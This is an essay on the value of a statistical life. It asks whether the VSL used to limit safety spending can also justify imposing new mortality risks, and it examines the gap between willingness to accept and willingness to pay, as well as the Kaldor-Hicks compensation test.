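# Spending to reduce mortality risk versus imposing new mortality risk

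## What the value of a statistical life is, and the inference drawn from it

The value of a statistical life, or VSL, is the sum of money governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. A statistical life is one expected death, summed from small risks to many people. If 100,000 people each run a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, the expected number of deaths among them is one. The VSL is the money people trade for a small change in their own risk of death, divided by that change. British officials call it the value of preventing a fatality, or VPF. Governments use it mainly in cost-benefit analysis, which judges a policy by whether its total benefits, in money, exceed its total costs. The cost of a crash barrier or a chimney filter is already in money, and the VSL converts the deaths it would prevent into the same unit.

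Officials can use the value of a statistical life to judge when a safety measure costs too much. Some critics think this practice commits governments to much more. The legal scholar Heinzerling (2000) argues in *The Rights of Statistical People* that a government that limits what it will pay to stop one person's activity from killing another has in effect declared that people may kill when not killing would be too expensive. Whether that follows depends partly on what the value measures, so this section explains the arithmetic first.

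### How researchers derive the figure

A person's willingness to pay is the most that person would give up for a reduction in risk. Waisman (2025), in *At Risk with No Benefit*, supposes that labour-market studies find people willing to pay $100, on average, to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Dividing the payment by the change in risk gives the VSL:

$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10,000,000

Adding up the payments gives the same answer. A group of 100,000 such people would together pay $10 million, or $100 each, to remove a risk that would kill one of them on average. Each person has named a price for a very small change in his chance of dying, rather than for his life.

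Most of the American evidence for the $100 comes from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than otherwise similar safer jobs, and economists treat the extra pay as the price of the risk. If one job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more, the implied VSL is again $10 million. This method has the advantage that workers are dealing in real money. But as the philosopher Wolff explains in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, a choice reveals someone's attitude to a risk only if they know about the risk, and people do buy dangerous products believing them safe. People also choose for several reasons, so a driver who pays extra for a safer car may just like the brand. Wolff cites a list of wage studies whose estimates range from $0.7 million to $16.3 million in 1997 dollars.

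The alternative is to ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death. A survey can hold everything except safety fixed, which a labour market never does. But respondents don't actually pay, and people handle tiny probabilities badly. Some offer more for a risk reduction in two steps than for the same reduction in one, and some offer the same sum for a large reduction as for a small one.

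Wolff outlines a way round this problem devised by the economist Michael Jones-Lee and his associates. A subject first considers a road accident that would put her in hospital but from which she would fully recover. She says what she would pay to avoid it and what compensation would make up for it, and a standard calculation combines the two sums into one. Then she says how large a risk of death she would run rather than have the accident. If avoiding the accident is worth £5,000 to her, and she would accept a risk of death of up to 1 in 400 instead, her VSL is £2 million. A risk of 1 in 400 is large enough for people to think about, but the method assumes that a risk a thousand times as great is worth a thousand times as much to avoid, and Wolff doubts that this is true.

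HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising spending, ranks evidence from behaviour above evidence from surveys, which it allows only where robust behavioural data are missing. Both differ from the older method, which valued a death at the earnings the economy lost. Under that method, a retired person in poor health could have a negative value, even though she might well pay to reduce her risk of dying.

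### The official figures

The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) effective from March 2026. At that rate, removing a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from one person is worth $142. The department's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) drew a value of $9.1 million for 2012 from the empirical literature. The department has since raised that value in line with prices and real incomes, rather than returning to the wage studies every year.

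The British figure is much lower. HM Treasury's Green Book refers officials to a Department for Transport data book for the sum. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices*, which despite its title uses 2023 prices, gives the department's average cost of a road death in Great Britain as £2,411,659, or about £24 for a 1 in 100,000 risk. The two countries measure slightly different things. The Department for Transport adds together lost output, medical costs and what it calls human costs (pain, grief and suffering), so the British figure still partly uses the old earnings method. Human costs made up about two-thirds of the total in the department's breakdown for 2012.

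Both governments apply an average value to everyone at risk, rich or poor. British appraisers also use a finer unit for health, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines length of life with state of health. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) gives a Green Book value of £70,000 per QALY.

### Why a safety budget needs a figure

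Wolff argues that anyone who accepts that a safety measure could be too expensive to be worth having needs to say what "too expensive" means, and preferably have a test for it. Cost-benefit analysis tests this by comparing the cost per death prevented with the VPF. If a device costs £1 million and will save two statistical lives over its working life, it costs £0.5 million per death prevented. This is below the VPF, so the official buys the device.

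An official who refuses to name a figure still has to choose. HM Treasury points out that leaving fatality risk out of an appraisal treats human safety as having no value. Deciding each case on feeling can also lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose an authority has $12 million and can spend it either on one programme that prevents one expected death or on improving three junctions, at $4 million each, which prevents one expected death per junction. If the authority chooses the single programme because its beneficiaries campaigned better, there will be two more expected deaths than if it had improved the junctions.

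Ranking measures by cost per death prevented is not enough to avoid that mistake, because the safety budget is not fixed and the money has other uses. The same $12 million could pay for hospitals or shorter journeys, or stay with taxpayers. To weigh safety against those alternatives, an official needs a rate of exchange, which the VSL provides. This use of the VSL is hard to object to, because the people whose taxes fund the programme are often the people it would protect, and they have shown by their own choices that they would rather spend some of the money on other things.

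### Two mirrored cases

Problems arise when someone applies the value of a statistical life to decisions about creating risks, rather than to decisions about spending to reduce them. Two cases with the same numbers illustrate the difference.

In the programme case, 100,000 people already face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death each, from a source the public authority did not create. A programme costing $12 million would remove the risk, preventing one expected death. The authority values a statistical life at $10 million, so it declines the programme and uses the money elsewhere.

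In the plant case, 100,000 people live around an industrial plant. The owner can gain $12 million by changing its process, but the change will expose each neighbour to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death that they do not face now. When he makes the change, he imposes a risk on them, meaning that his action exposes them to a chance of harm they would not otherwise have faced from him.

The $10 million figure keeps the arithmetic simple. At the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million, the authority ought to buy the programme and the plant's gain would be less than the harm, but raising the $12 million to $17 million in both cases restores the original conclusions. In each case, compared with the alternative, one more death is expected and someone has $12 million more to use. The spread of outcomes is also the same. If the individual risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies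 is about 37 percent, the chance that exactly one person dies is about the same, and the chance of two or more deaths is about 26 percent.

Standard cost-benefit analysis gives no weight to the remaining differences. Waisman's example is a regulation that would cost $12 million and save one statistical life, which fails the test by $2 million. He points out that it fails whether the people at risk are customers, employees or strangers, and whether or not they benefit from the activity that endangers them. If the regulation limits pollution, an official who rejects it on these grounds has decided that a plant may leave its neighbours at risk because protecting them costs too much, which is very close to the plant case.

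Regulators do deal with cases like this. Waisman describes the US Environmental Protection Agency's analysis of wastewater from steam-driven power stations, which carries lead and other metals into rivers. The people at risk were anglers and members of their households who ate the fish, and many of them may have had no stake in the power stations as customers, workers or shareholders. The agency used the VSL to value the heart disease deaths that reducing lead would prevent, which came to $12.8 million a year for the two strictest rules it considered.

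### The inference in four steps

Someone who accepts the authority's decision in the programme case can argue from it to the owner's decision in the plant case as follows.

1. Added risk costs what added safety costs. If a neighbour would pay $100 to be rid of a 1 in 100,000 risk, then putting that risk on her costs her $100, and the neighbours together lose $10 million.
2. A gain above that cost justifies the risk. The owner gains $12 million, which exceeds $10 million.
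3. Causing a death is on a par with not preventing it. The authority let one expected death happen for the sake of $12 million, and the owner brings one about for the same sum.
4. What a regulator may do, anyone may do. The authority was entitled to decide by comparing money with expected deaths, and so is the owner.

The owner may therefore go ahead, and so may anybody else whose expected profit per expected death exceeds the official figure.

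The $100 measures willingness to pay for safety, but the plant case calls for willingness to accept, which is the least a person would take as payment for an increase in risk. The owner's $12 million comes to $120 a neighbour, so if the neighbours would on average want more than that, his gain would not cover their compensation and the argument for the plan would fail. The claim that a sufficient gain justifies the risk relies on the potential compensation test, or Kaldor-Hicks test, which a change passes if the gainers could compensate the losers and still gain. The owner could give every neighbour $100 and keep $2 million, but the test does not require him to pay them anything.

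Treating the two deaths as equivalent means rejecting the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which many people believe makes causing a harm harder to justify than failing to prevent one. Extending the inference from a regulator to a business owner also ignores that the regulator answers to everyone affected, while the owner answers to himself.

Denying any of the four premises blocks the inference, but it does not show that the owner acts wrongly, since something else might justify running the plant. Every driver, for example, imposes small risks of death on strangers, and hardly anyone thinks the VSL is needed to justify driving. The inference would provide a general permission to impose risks, requiring only an official VSL and a profit forecast.

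### Heinzerling's puzzle and the economists' answer

Heinzerling thinks almost nobody believes in such a permission. In her example, no one accepts that a man may shoot another because the death is worth $10 million to him and current estimates of the value of life are lower. The victim has a right not to be shot, however much the gunman would profit. Philosophers would call this right a constraint, a moral limit on how one may treat others that holds even when crossing it would produce more good. Yet people also die from pollution that others emit, and she finds it has become common to argue that this harm may continue whenever stopping it would cost more than the monetary value assigned to the deaths. She asks why we treat the two cases so differently.

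Economists reply that the VSL covers small risks to people whom nobody can identify in advance, and that they never offered it as the price of a named person. In a 1993 memo quoted by Heinzerling, the US Department of Transportation told staff not to write that it had set the value of life at $2.5 million, and to write instead that research makes this a reasonable estimate of what people will pay for safety per statistical life saved. HM Treasury likewise states that the VPF is not the value of a life, and that officials should not use it in emergencies or rescues.

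Wolff imagines a game of Russian roulette, played for money, with a gun that has a variable number of barrels. With one bullet in two million barrels, most people would play for a small sum, perhaps a pound. With one bullet in two barrels, the risk is a million times as great and a proportional price would be £1 million, which someone could rationally turn down. No sum would be enough to accept certain death, because the money is no use to someone who has died. The $10 million figure therefore holds only for small risks. A man who aims a gun at someone and fires imposes a risk far too large for the figure to apply, so he cannot appeal to it.

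Heinzerling attacks both halves of the answer, the part about unidentified people and the part about risk.

Heinzerling doubts that whether a victim is identified even explains how people react. When someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules in 1982, nobody could tell who would swallow one, but that did not make the public response milder. A homeless person asking for help on the pavement is clearly identified, yet most passers-by give a coin or nothing. After the Turkish earthquake of August 1999, rescuers came from distant countries to dig for people whose names they did not know. Heinzerling suspects that people respond when they identify *with* the victim, which is a poor foundation for anyone's rights. Almost any endangered person can also be described as either identified or statistical. For example, the homeless person can be described as an individual who is hungry tonight or as one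 case of poverty among many.

In her view, scientific uncertainty doesn't justify changing the value of life either. If the risk estimates are unreliable, analysts should correct the probabilities instead. And if no one will actually die, the benefit of preventing those deaths is zero, so any positive sum is wrong, including $5 million.

The argument is weak as psychology because her examples differ in much more than whether the victims are identified. A poisoner at large frightens people in a way that homelessness does not. The moral point is stronger and does not depend on the psychology. Poisoning one capsule in a hundred thousand is at least as wrong as poisoning one's brother, and not knowing the victim's identity is no defence.

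Statistical victims are also real. Wolff observed that about 3,500 people a year were dying on British roads when he wrote, and that one could forecast the next year's total with some confidence without knowing who would die. The totals have since fallen but remain about as predictable. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) counts 1,602 deaths in 2024, and the transport research company TRL (2026) gives 1,538 for 2025.

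Heinzerling responds to the claim that a statistical life is only a bundle of small risks by arguing that analysts do not act as though they believe it. If the VSL priced only the risk, the death would be a further loss, and analysts should either add a sum for it or admit that their estimates of benefits are far too low, but they do neither. They discount future benefits from the probable date of death, whereas someone valuing risk would use the date of exposure. They also divide the VSL into values for individual years of life, even though a risk is not made up of years.

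Her best evidence here is a US Food and Drug Administration analysis of mammography standards. The agency took a VSL of $5 million from studies mostly of male blue-collar workers aged about 30. It spread that value over their remaining 44.2 years at a discount rate of 7 percent to get $368,000 a year, then adjusted for disability to reach $373,000 per QALY. It applied this figure to women with breast cancer.

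An economist can answer part of this objection. The $100 that someone pays to escape a risk already reflects how much she wants not to die, so adding a separate sum for the death would count it twice. The dispute is about whether to judge the risk ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by what happens to each person. Ex ante, all 100,000 people lose a little, whereas ex post, nearly all of them lose nothing and perhaps one dies. Waisman sides with Heinzerling. He treats exposure to a risk and the loss of one's remaining life as two setbacks, and thinks the VSL captures the exposure at best. The mammography figure is harder to defend on either view, because the agency had turned one group's price for workplace risk into a general price for a year of anybody's life. But an economist could condemn that use of the number and still keep the answer about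 the shooting.

### Why the plant case survives the answer

If the economists are right that the VSL applies only to small risks to unidentified people, it doesn't apply to the gunman, but it still applies to the plant. Each neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 risk, the same size of risk the arithmetic began with, and nobody can say which of them will die. The plant case therefore has every feature that qualifies the programme case for the VSL. The restriction identifies the risks for which the VSL is accurate, but the VSL can be accurate for a risk that it was wrong to impose.

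The shooting and the plant also differ in intent, which the economists' answer leaves out. The gunman wants his victim dead because the death earns him the $10 million, whereas the plant's owner would be glad if no neighbour were harmed. This difference probably accounts for much of the horror at the shooting, and it means that Heinzerling's example cannot condemn the plant by itself. It doesn't clear the plant, though, because the owner has still imposed a risk for money on people who will receive none of it. Anyone who thinks he may not do this has to find a fault in one of the four steps. The most straightforward place to look is the price, since a neighbour who would pay $100 to be rid of the risk might not accept $100 to bear it.

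## Whether people price added risk as they price added safety

The plant owner gains $120 per neighbour, a fifth more than the $100 each neighbour would pay to escape the risk. If a typical neighbour wants even a quarter more than that $100 to bear the risk, the owner's gain is too small to compensate her. Standard economic theory implies that she won't want more than she would pay to escape it, but most surveys have found that people want several times more.

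### What the standard model implies

Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2014) set out the usual model in *Willingness to accept equals willingness to pay for labor market estimates*. A person gets utility (economists' measure of how well off she is) from her wealth while she is alive, and none if she dies. Her expected utility is her utility while alive multiplied by her chance of surviving, and she will accept a new risk if the payment keeps her expected utility as high as before.

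For example, suppose her wealth w is $1 million and her utility while alive is ln(w/k), where k is the wealth at which she would be indifferent between living and dying. The logarithm means that an extra dollar matters less to her the richer she is. If ln(w/k) = 10, k is about $45.

Now someone proposes to expose her to a new risk of death q, in return for a payment A. Her expected utility was 10, and under the proposal it would be (1 − q) × ln((w + A)/k). Setting the two equal and solving for A gives the least she would take:

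payment demanded = w(e^(10q/(1 − q)) − 1)

If she already faces the risk, her expected utility is 10(1 − q), and she will pay to remove it until her utility without the risk has fallen to that level:

payment offered = w(1 − e^(−10q))

| Risk | Payment demanded to bear it | Payment offered to remove it | Demand ÷ offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100.01 | $100.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,060 | $9,950 | 1.01 |
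| 1 in 100 | $106,000 | $95,000 | 1.12 |
| 1 in 10 | $2.04 million | $0.63 million | 3.2 |
| 1 in 2 | $22 billion | $0.99 million | 22,000 |

At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the sum she would pay to remove the risk and the sum she would demand to accept it differ by about a cent. At 1 in 2, they are very different. She would pay all but about $6,700 of her million to remove the risk, and she cannot pay more than she owns. Her demand has no such limit, and it is high because she has only an even chance of living to spend the money. As the risk approaches certainty, her demand rises without limit, as it does for the player in Wolff's game of Russian roulette.

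The exact sums depend on the logarithm and on the number 10, but whenever utility changes smoothly, a very small increase in risk has the same price as a very small decrease. Kniesner and colleagues check this with American wages. A worker who moves to a job with an extra 5 in 100,000 risk of death earns about $350 a year more, or 0.7 percent of average income, and they calculate that this extra income would change the worker's VSL by less than half of one percent.

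So the first step of the inference is sound on the standard model. Each neighbour would accept $120 to bear the plant's risk and be almost $20 better off.

### What people say they would accept

Survey answers are very different from this. In 1997 and 1998, New Zealand's Land Transport Safety Authority interviewed people across the country to update its value of road safety. Because some policies make roads more dangerous, the researchers asked about increases in risk as well as reductions. *The Willingness to Accept Value of Statistical Life* (Guria, Leung and colleagues, 2005) describes the results.

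The interviews took place at home and lasted about 45 to 50 minutes, half of which was preparation. People thought about injuries of different severity, compared their household's road risk with the regional average, and considered what else they could buy with sums from NZ$20 to NZ$5,000 a year. The interviewer then asked them to imagine that their household had to move to one of two areas. In Area X, road safety and the cost of living were the same as at home. In Area Y, everyone in the household would face a 20 percent higher risk of death or injury on the roads, but living there would cost less.

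A laptop showed an initial saving of $20, $100 or $400 a year, chosen at random. The computer raised the saving each time the respondent preferred the safer area and lowered it each time she preferred the cheaper one, until she found it hard to choose. The researchers recorded that saving as her household's willingness to accept. They measured willingness to pay the same way, using a more expensive Area Z that was 20 or 50 percent safer than Area X. The household had to move in every case, so nobody could choose Area X just to avoid moving.

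For 510 of the respondents, the increase and the reduction in risk were both 20 percent. Their median demand for accepting the increase was $2,250 a year and their median offer for the reduction was $275, a ratio of about eight. Averages are harder to compare, because more than 90 people said no finite sum would be enough. Guria and colleagues counted those refusals, and every answer above $20,000, as $20,000. Even with that cap, the average demand was $6,280 and the average offer was $1,672. The researchers conclude that people wanted at least three or four times as much to accept the extra risk as they would pay for the extra safety.

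Several checks suggest these answers were not just noise. Neither the initial sum nor the order of the questions made a significant difference. People also offered more for a larger reduction, which respondents in many such surveys fail to do. The median offer was $275 for a 20 percent reduction and $600 for a 50 percent reduction, which is roughly proportional. But the sums cover injuries as well as deaths, and the move was hypothetical.

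In *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) studied how more than 1,500 consumers would trade money against the health risks of using an insecticide and a toilet bowl cleaner. The consumers put a much higher dollar value on increases in risk than on decreases. They would also pay a premium to eliminate one of the risks rather than reduce it. Such a premium could matter for the plant, whose neighbours start with no risk from the new process.

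*A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tuncel and Hammitt, 2014) pooled studies of many kinds of goods. The average ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay was 3.28 overall and 5.09 for health and safety, as cited in *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services* (Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues, 2020). The health and safety average comes from 41 experiments in 11 studies, according to a table published by the European Chemicals Agency. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods, for people with experience of trading the good, and in studies that gave people an incentive to answer truthfully. It was also smaller in newer studies, and better methods only partly explain that decline. Tuncel and Hammitt concluded that hypothetical questions and weak methods could not account for the whole gap.

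Rotteveel and colleagues then ran a meta-analysis for health care alone and found a much smaller gap. The ratios in its 13 papers ranged from 0.60 to 4.01. For six of the papers they obtained the individual answers, which gave a ratio of 1.86, or 1.70 after adjusting for age, sex and income. This calculation had to leave out anyone who answered zero. That probably made the gap look smaller, because 299 people offered nothing yet demanded something, while only 69 did the reverse. The goods also included services such as informal care, which are unlike a risk of death from a factory.

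The owner's $12 million gain would not cover what the neighbours would want at any of these averages. Between them, they would want $17 million at a ratio of 1.7, $30 million at 3, and about $51 million at 5.09.

### What workers accept when they change jobs

Kniesner and colleagues doubt that such ratios apply to real decisions about mortal danger. They followed 2,036 men in an American household survey between 1993 and 2001, and matched each man's industry and occupation to the corresponding rate of fatal accidents. Job changes give some evidence of how much extra pay men will accept for more risk and how much pay they will give up for more safety. About 51 percent of the job changers moved to lower risk and 46 percent to higher risk.

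Kniesner and colleagues' main estimate of the VSL is $7.7 million, in 2001 dollars, for men who changed jobs at any time in the period. It rises to $8.3 million when only the years in which they changed jobs are counted. Both estimates assume that increases and decreases in risk have the same price. Without that assumption, the VSL for men who ever changed jobs was $6.5 million for increases in risk and $6.6 million for decreases. In the years when they changed jobs, it was $8.3 million for increases and $6.8 million for decreases. Neither difference was statistically significant.

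That is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds, because the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the $6.5 million runs from minus $4.0 million to $17.2 million, so these data cannot show that the men received anything for the extra risk. For the ratio of acceptance to payment, the intervals reach 2.83 in one sample and 3.37 in the other. When the authors average fatality rates over three years to remove some random variation, the upper ends fall to about 1.4, which counts against a ratio of three or five among workers. But in simpler statistical models, which the authors trust less, ratios of five or six remain possible. The owner's case fails at any ratio above 1.2, so even the narrower intervals do not rule out a ratio at which it fails.

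The method also depends on dangerous work paying more because it is dangerous. In *Risk without reward* (2023), Dorman and Boden call this extra pay a myth and criticise people who use it to argue that workers need little protection from regulators. Kniesner and colleagues found that the estimated VSL was insignificant or negative among men who stayed in their jobs, a result a critic could cite. They respond that risk varies far more for men who change jobs, so its price has to be estimated from those men.

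Even if the wage estimates are right, they describe only workers who chose riskier jobs. Those workers' raises were at least as large as the minimum they would have accepted for the added risk. Workers who would have required more kept their old jobs, so the data don't show how much more they would have required. The plant's neighbours will include people like them, who can't decline the risk the owner imposes.

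Kniesner and colleagues give good reasons why workers might show little or no gap between how they price added risk and added safety. Workers choose jobs repeatedly, learn about the hazards from experience, and can move towards danger or away from it. They also move from one small risk of death, around 1 in 25,000, to another, whereas in most experiments people give up something they own for certain, such as a mug. Plott and Zeiler made even that gap disappear by training their subjects thoroughly. But hardly any of this is true of the plant's neighbours, who have never traded its risk and didn't ask to.

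The wage evidence does raise a different problem for critics of the owner. The extra pay for a dangerous job looks like payment for accepting a risk, so perhaps the American VSL already measures willingness to accept. In that case the $10 million doesn't need to be multiplied for the plant, and the authority has been overvaluing its safety programmes. Kniesner and colleagues note that an earlier review of many kinds of goods found an average ratio of 7.2 between willingness to accept and willingness to pay, and that dividing by this ratio would cut a VSL of $7 million to about $1 million. They reject the correction because workers move both into and out of riskier jobs, and wage studies estimate an average rate across the market. British officials face a milder version of the problem, because the method devised by Jones-Lee and his associates combines people's stated willingness to pay and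 willingness to accept.

### Four explanations and what each means for policy

Guria and colleagues sort the proposed explanations of the gap into four groups. Whether officials have a reason to put a higher value on added risk than on added safety depends on which explanation is right.

One explanation is that safety has no close substitute. If money is a poor replacement for something, people will need a lot of money to make up for losing it. In one experiment that Guria and colleagues cite, the gap for a chocolate bar vanished once people had practised trading, while the gap for a small risk of food poisoning from a sandwich persisted. An official who accepts this explanation has a reason to value increases in risk more highly than reductions. But the explanation does not easily account for the size of the gap. Other experimenters have found persistent gaps for mugs and pens, which are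 easy to replace. People also give up safety for convenience whenever they drive instead of taking public transport. In the model above, money is a poor substitute for survival when the risk is 1 in 2, but remains a close one when the risk is 1 in 100,000.

Another explanation, which Guria and colleagues favour, is that people judge changes from a reference point, usually their present situation (reference dependence), and weigh losses from that point more heavily than equal gains (loss aversion). Either would be a real part of people's preferences, so an official would again have a case for using two values.

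Loss aversion can apply to money or to safety. Kniesner and colleagues describe both versions, which can be added to the model above. If people are averse to losing money, and each loss carries an extra penalty of twice the ordinary loss of utility, the amount they would pay to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk falls from $100 to about $33. The amount they demand to accept the same added risk stays at $100. If they are instead averse to becoming less safe, with an extra penalty of 20 units of utility multiplied by the added risk, the amount they demand rises from $100 to $300 and the amount they would pay stays at $100. The demand is three times the offer in both cases. But in the money version, loss aversion lowers what people will pay for safety, so the authority may have been wrong to decline its programme. In the safety version, the programme keeps its value and only the compensation demanded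 for new danger increases.

Loss aversion might explain why people demand more to accept added risk than they would pay for added safety. Guria and colleagues worry that it can do so only if people mind losing money less than losing other things, since paying for safety also means giving up money. The worry seems misplaced, because reluctance to part with money lowers what people offer for safety and so widens the gap.

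Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017) raise a more serious difficulty. In *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, they found a slightly negative correlation across all respondents between what people demanded and what they offered. The gap between a person's demand and her offer was also unrelated to her loss aversion, which they measured separately. They did not study risks of death, but if the same is true of those risks, nobody could work out a neighbour's demand by multiplying her offer by three, and the owner would have to ask her.

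The gap may also come from the survey questions. Someone who vaguely thinks a change in risk is worth between $200 and $500 may cautiously say $200 as a buyer and $500 as a seller. Others answer in protest at paying more tax or at an agency that proposes to endanger them. People asked to buy a small reduction may think about how unlikely an accident is, while people asked to sell may imagine having the accident after taking the money. If errors like these produce the gap, researchers need better surveys and officials have no reason yet to adopt two values. One experiment, in which people bid to avoid, or to be paid for, swallowing something foul-tasting but harmless, gives this some support. The payments they demanded fell over repeated rounds, although other auctions showed no such fall. The seller who imagines the accident is also not clearly making an error, because an injury could reasonably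 be worse for someone who had sold their safety.

The last possibility is that most people have no settled price for a small change in risk and make one up when an interviewer asks. Guria and colleagues admit that the lesson for policy is then unclear. This would weaken the owner's case more than a high price would, because he claims that the risk costs each neighbour $100 and no true figure would exist. The authority would also lack a sound figure for its programme, but it has to divide its budget somehow, whereas the owner can leave his process unchanged.

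Even an official who believes that the gap reflects real preferences may not like the results of using two values. In an example from Guria and colleagues, each death prevented is valued at $4 million and each death added at $10 million. Repealing a safety rule would save $80 million and lead to 10 more deaths. That money could pay for a project that prevents 30 deaths. If the added deaths are valued at $4 million each, the repeal goes through, and if the savings go to the project, 20 fewer people die overall. At $10 million each, the added deaths are valued at $100 million, which is more than the repeal would save, so the rule stays and the project goes unfunded.

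In another example from Guria and colleagues, a traffic scheme costing $50 million would prevent 50 deaths in one area and add 25 in another. If every life is valued at $4 million, the net 25 lives saved are worth $100 million, twice the scheme's cost. If each life lost is instead valued at $10 million, the lives saved are worth $200 million and the lives lost $250 million, so the scheme fails even without the cost of the roadworks. Guria and colleagues find such results uncomfortable and want more study before officials use the higher value widely. Their discomfort is reasonable if only the total number of deaths matters. But residents of the second area might say that the single-value method is at fault because it leaves out their objection to the added risk.

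### Which measure fits someone with a right not to be endangered

Asking what a person would pay to remove a risk assumes that she must bear it unless she pays, while asking what she would accept to bear it assumes that she is entitled to safety unless she agrees to sell it. If the neighbours have a right not to be endangered by the plant, the relevant price is the amount they would accept to give up that right. The owner can't use the $100 they would pay to avoid the risk, because he had no standing to ask them to pay for safety that was already theirs.

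This is simple enough while the plant's new process is only a plan, but it becomes harder once the danger exists. In *Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure*, Knetsch, Riyanto and Zong discuss clearing a blocked road. Analysts usually value the work at what people would pay to have the road reopened. They think the proper measure is the compensation people would need for leaving it blocked, because an open road is their normal state and the blockage is a loss. Analysts who use the usual measure assume that people's reference point moves as soon as the loss occurs, so that every repair counts as a gain.

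The same assumption would help a polluter. If the owner changes his process first and a regulator considers the matter a year later, removing the risk looks like an improvement, and the regulator asks what the neighbours would pay for it. That sum is lower than what they would have demanded to accept the risk, so the owner benefits from having acted without asking. The anglers in Waisman's example were in a similar position, because power stations were already discharging metals into the rivers when the agency valued a reduction. The agency should have asked what the anglers would accept for letting the discharges continue if they had a right to cleaner fish, and what they would pay for a reduction if they did not. A survey can measure either sum, but which one an official should use depends on who was entitled to what.

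So the first step of the inference contains a moral assumption. Someone who charges the owner $100 per neighbour assumes either that people price added risk and added safety equally, which most of the survey evidence contradicts, or that the neighbours have no claim to their present safety.

Using willingness to accept to price the plant's risk neither removes the advantage of wealth nor rules the risk out. In the standard model, a neighbour with $100,000 instead of $1 million would demand only about $7.70 to accept the risk, roughly what she would pay to avoid it. And if the owner stood to gain $60 million, he could cover the neighbours' demands even at the average ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay for health and safety.

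If one neighbour sincerely holds that no finite sum would be enough, the neighbours' total demand is unlimited and no gain can cover it. Guria and colleagues counted refusals as $20,000, which is a sensible way to compute an average, but an owner who did the same would be overruling the people who refused. Even the neighbours with a finite price have only said what they would want to receive, and the owner has not offered to pay them.

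## Whether a gain large enough to compensate the people at risk justifies the risk

Suppose, in the plant owner's favour, that each neighbour really would accept $100 to bear the risk. The new process then passes the potential compensation test because the owner could pay them all and still keep $2 million of the $12 million. It passes even if he pays them nothing and keeps the full amount.

### What the test measures

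If the owner did pay, no neighbour would think herself worse off and he would be richer. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. Hardly any policy qualifies, because almost all of them leave somebody worse off. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks therefore backed the weaker test, which does not require payment. A change that passes is efficient in their sense, meaning that its gains are worth more in money than its losses. The test appealed to economists because it seemed to let them rank policies without comparing one person's well-being with another's.

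But a total does not show who gains and who loses. Suppose a man takes a bicycle that is worth $100 to its owner and $120 to him. He could pay her $100 and still be $20 ahead, so the taking passes the test even though it is theft. Waisman faults cost-benefit analysis for ignoring who bears the costs, and cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's observation that, under ordinary morality, a person may not inflict even a minor loss on someone else against her wish to get a larger gain for himself.

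A defender of the test can reply that governments make thousands of decisions, so people who lose from one will gain from others, or that analysts should seek the largest total gain and leave its distribution to the tax system. These replies partly justify using the test for a public budget, but they do little to justify the owner's imposing a risk on his neighbours. The neighbours have no reason to expect that other people's plants will make up for their losses, and the tax system cannot compensate those who die.

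John Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, argues that the test fails even as a measure of improvement. In practice, analysts add up what the gainers would pay and subtract what the losers would demand. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that this sum can be positive even when the gainers could not compensate the losers, because large transfers change prices. Tibor Scitovsky had shown in 1941 that the sum can be positive both for a move from one situation to another and for the move back. Economists revised the test to require that the move pass and the move back fail, but Terence Gorman showed in 1955 that the revised test can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

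These failures matter less for one plant than for a reform of the whole economy, since $12 million is too little to change many prices. The effect of wealth is a more serious problem for the test. If all 100,000 neighbours had $100,000 each instead of $1 million, they would together demand about $770,000 in compensation in the standard model. An owner who stood to gain $800,000 could therefore pass the test near the poorer neighbours but would fail it badly near the richer ones, even though the plant would cause one expected death in either place.

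### The workers behind the figure

The $10 million figure comes largely from the extra wages that employers pay workers for dangerous jobs. Those wages are evidence of a price for the risk only because a worker who thinks the extra pay is too little can turn the job down. The owner applies that price to people with whom he has made no bargain. He is like someone who moves into a house without buying it because it is worth more to him than the prices other houses on the street have sold for.

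Waisman has argued elsewhere that officials can more easily defend using the VSL for the risks of consumer products, because consumers benefit from the product and tend to pay for making it safer. The plant's neighbours may not benefit from the plant or pay for making it safer.

Some workers have no better offer, and some do not know how dangerous the job is. These are reasons to doubt that they fully agreed to their risk, but they hardly show that the neighbours agreed to theirs.

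A worker who dies in an accident has also received only his wages. They included extra pay for the risk, but he would not have agreed to die for that amount. If compensation is supposed to leave people no worse off, the extra pay did not compensate him either.

### Why no sum compensates the person who dies

In *Trying to Value a Life*, Broome (1978) starts from the version of the compensation test in which the gainers actually pay, because he thinks most people now accept that the test is invalid otherwise. The value of a loss is then the smallest sum that would fully compensate the person who suffers it. If a project will kill someone immediately and she can leave nothing to anyone, no finite sum is enough, because she cannot use money once she is dead. Any project that causes a death would therefore have an infinite cost and fail the test, except perhaps one that also saved lives.

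The economist E. J. Mishan had noticed this problem in 1969, and economists adopted his way around it. Usually no one can name beforehand the people a project will kill, so Mishan proposed adding up the finite sums people would accept for the extra risk and counting the total as the project's cost.

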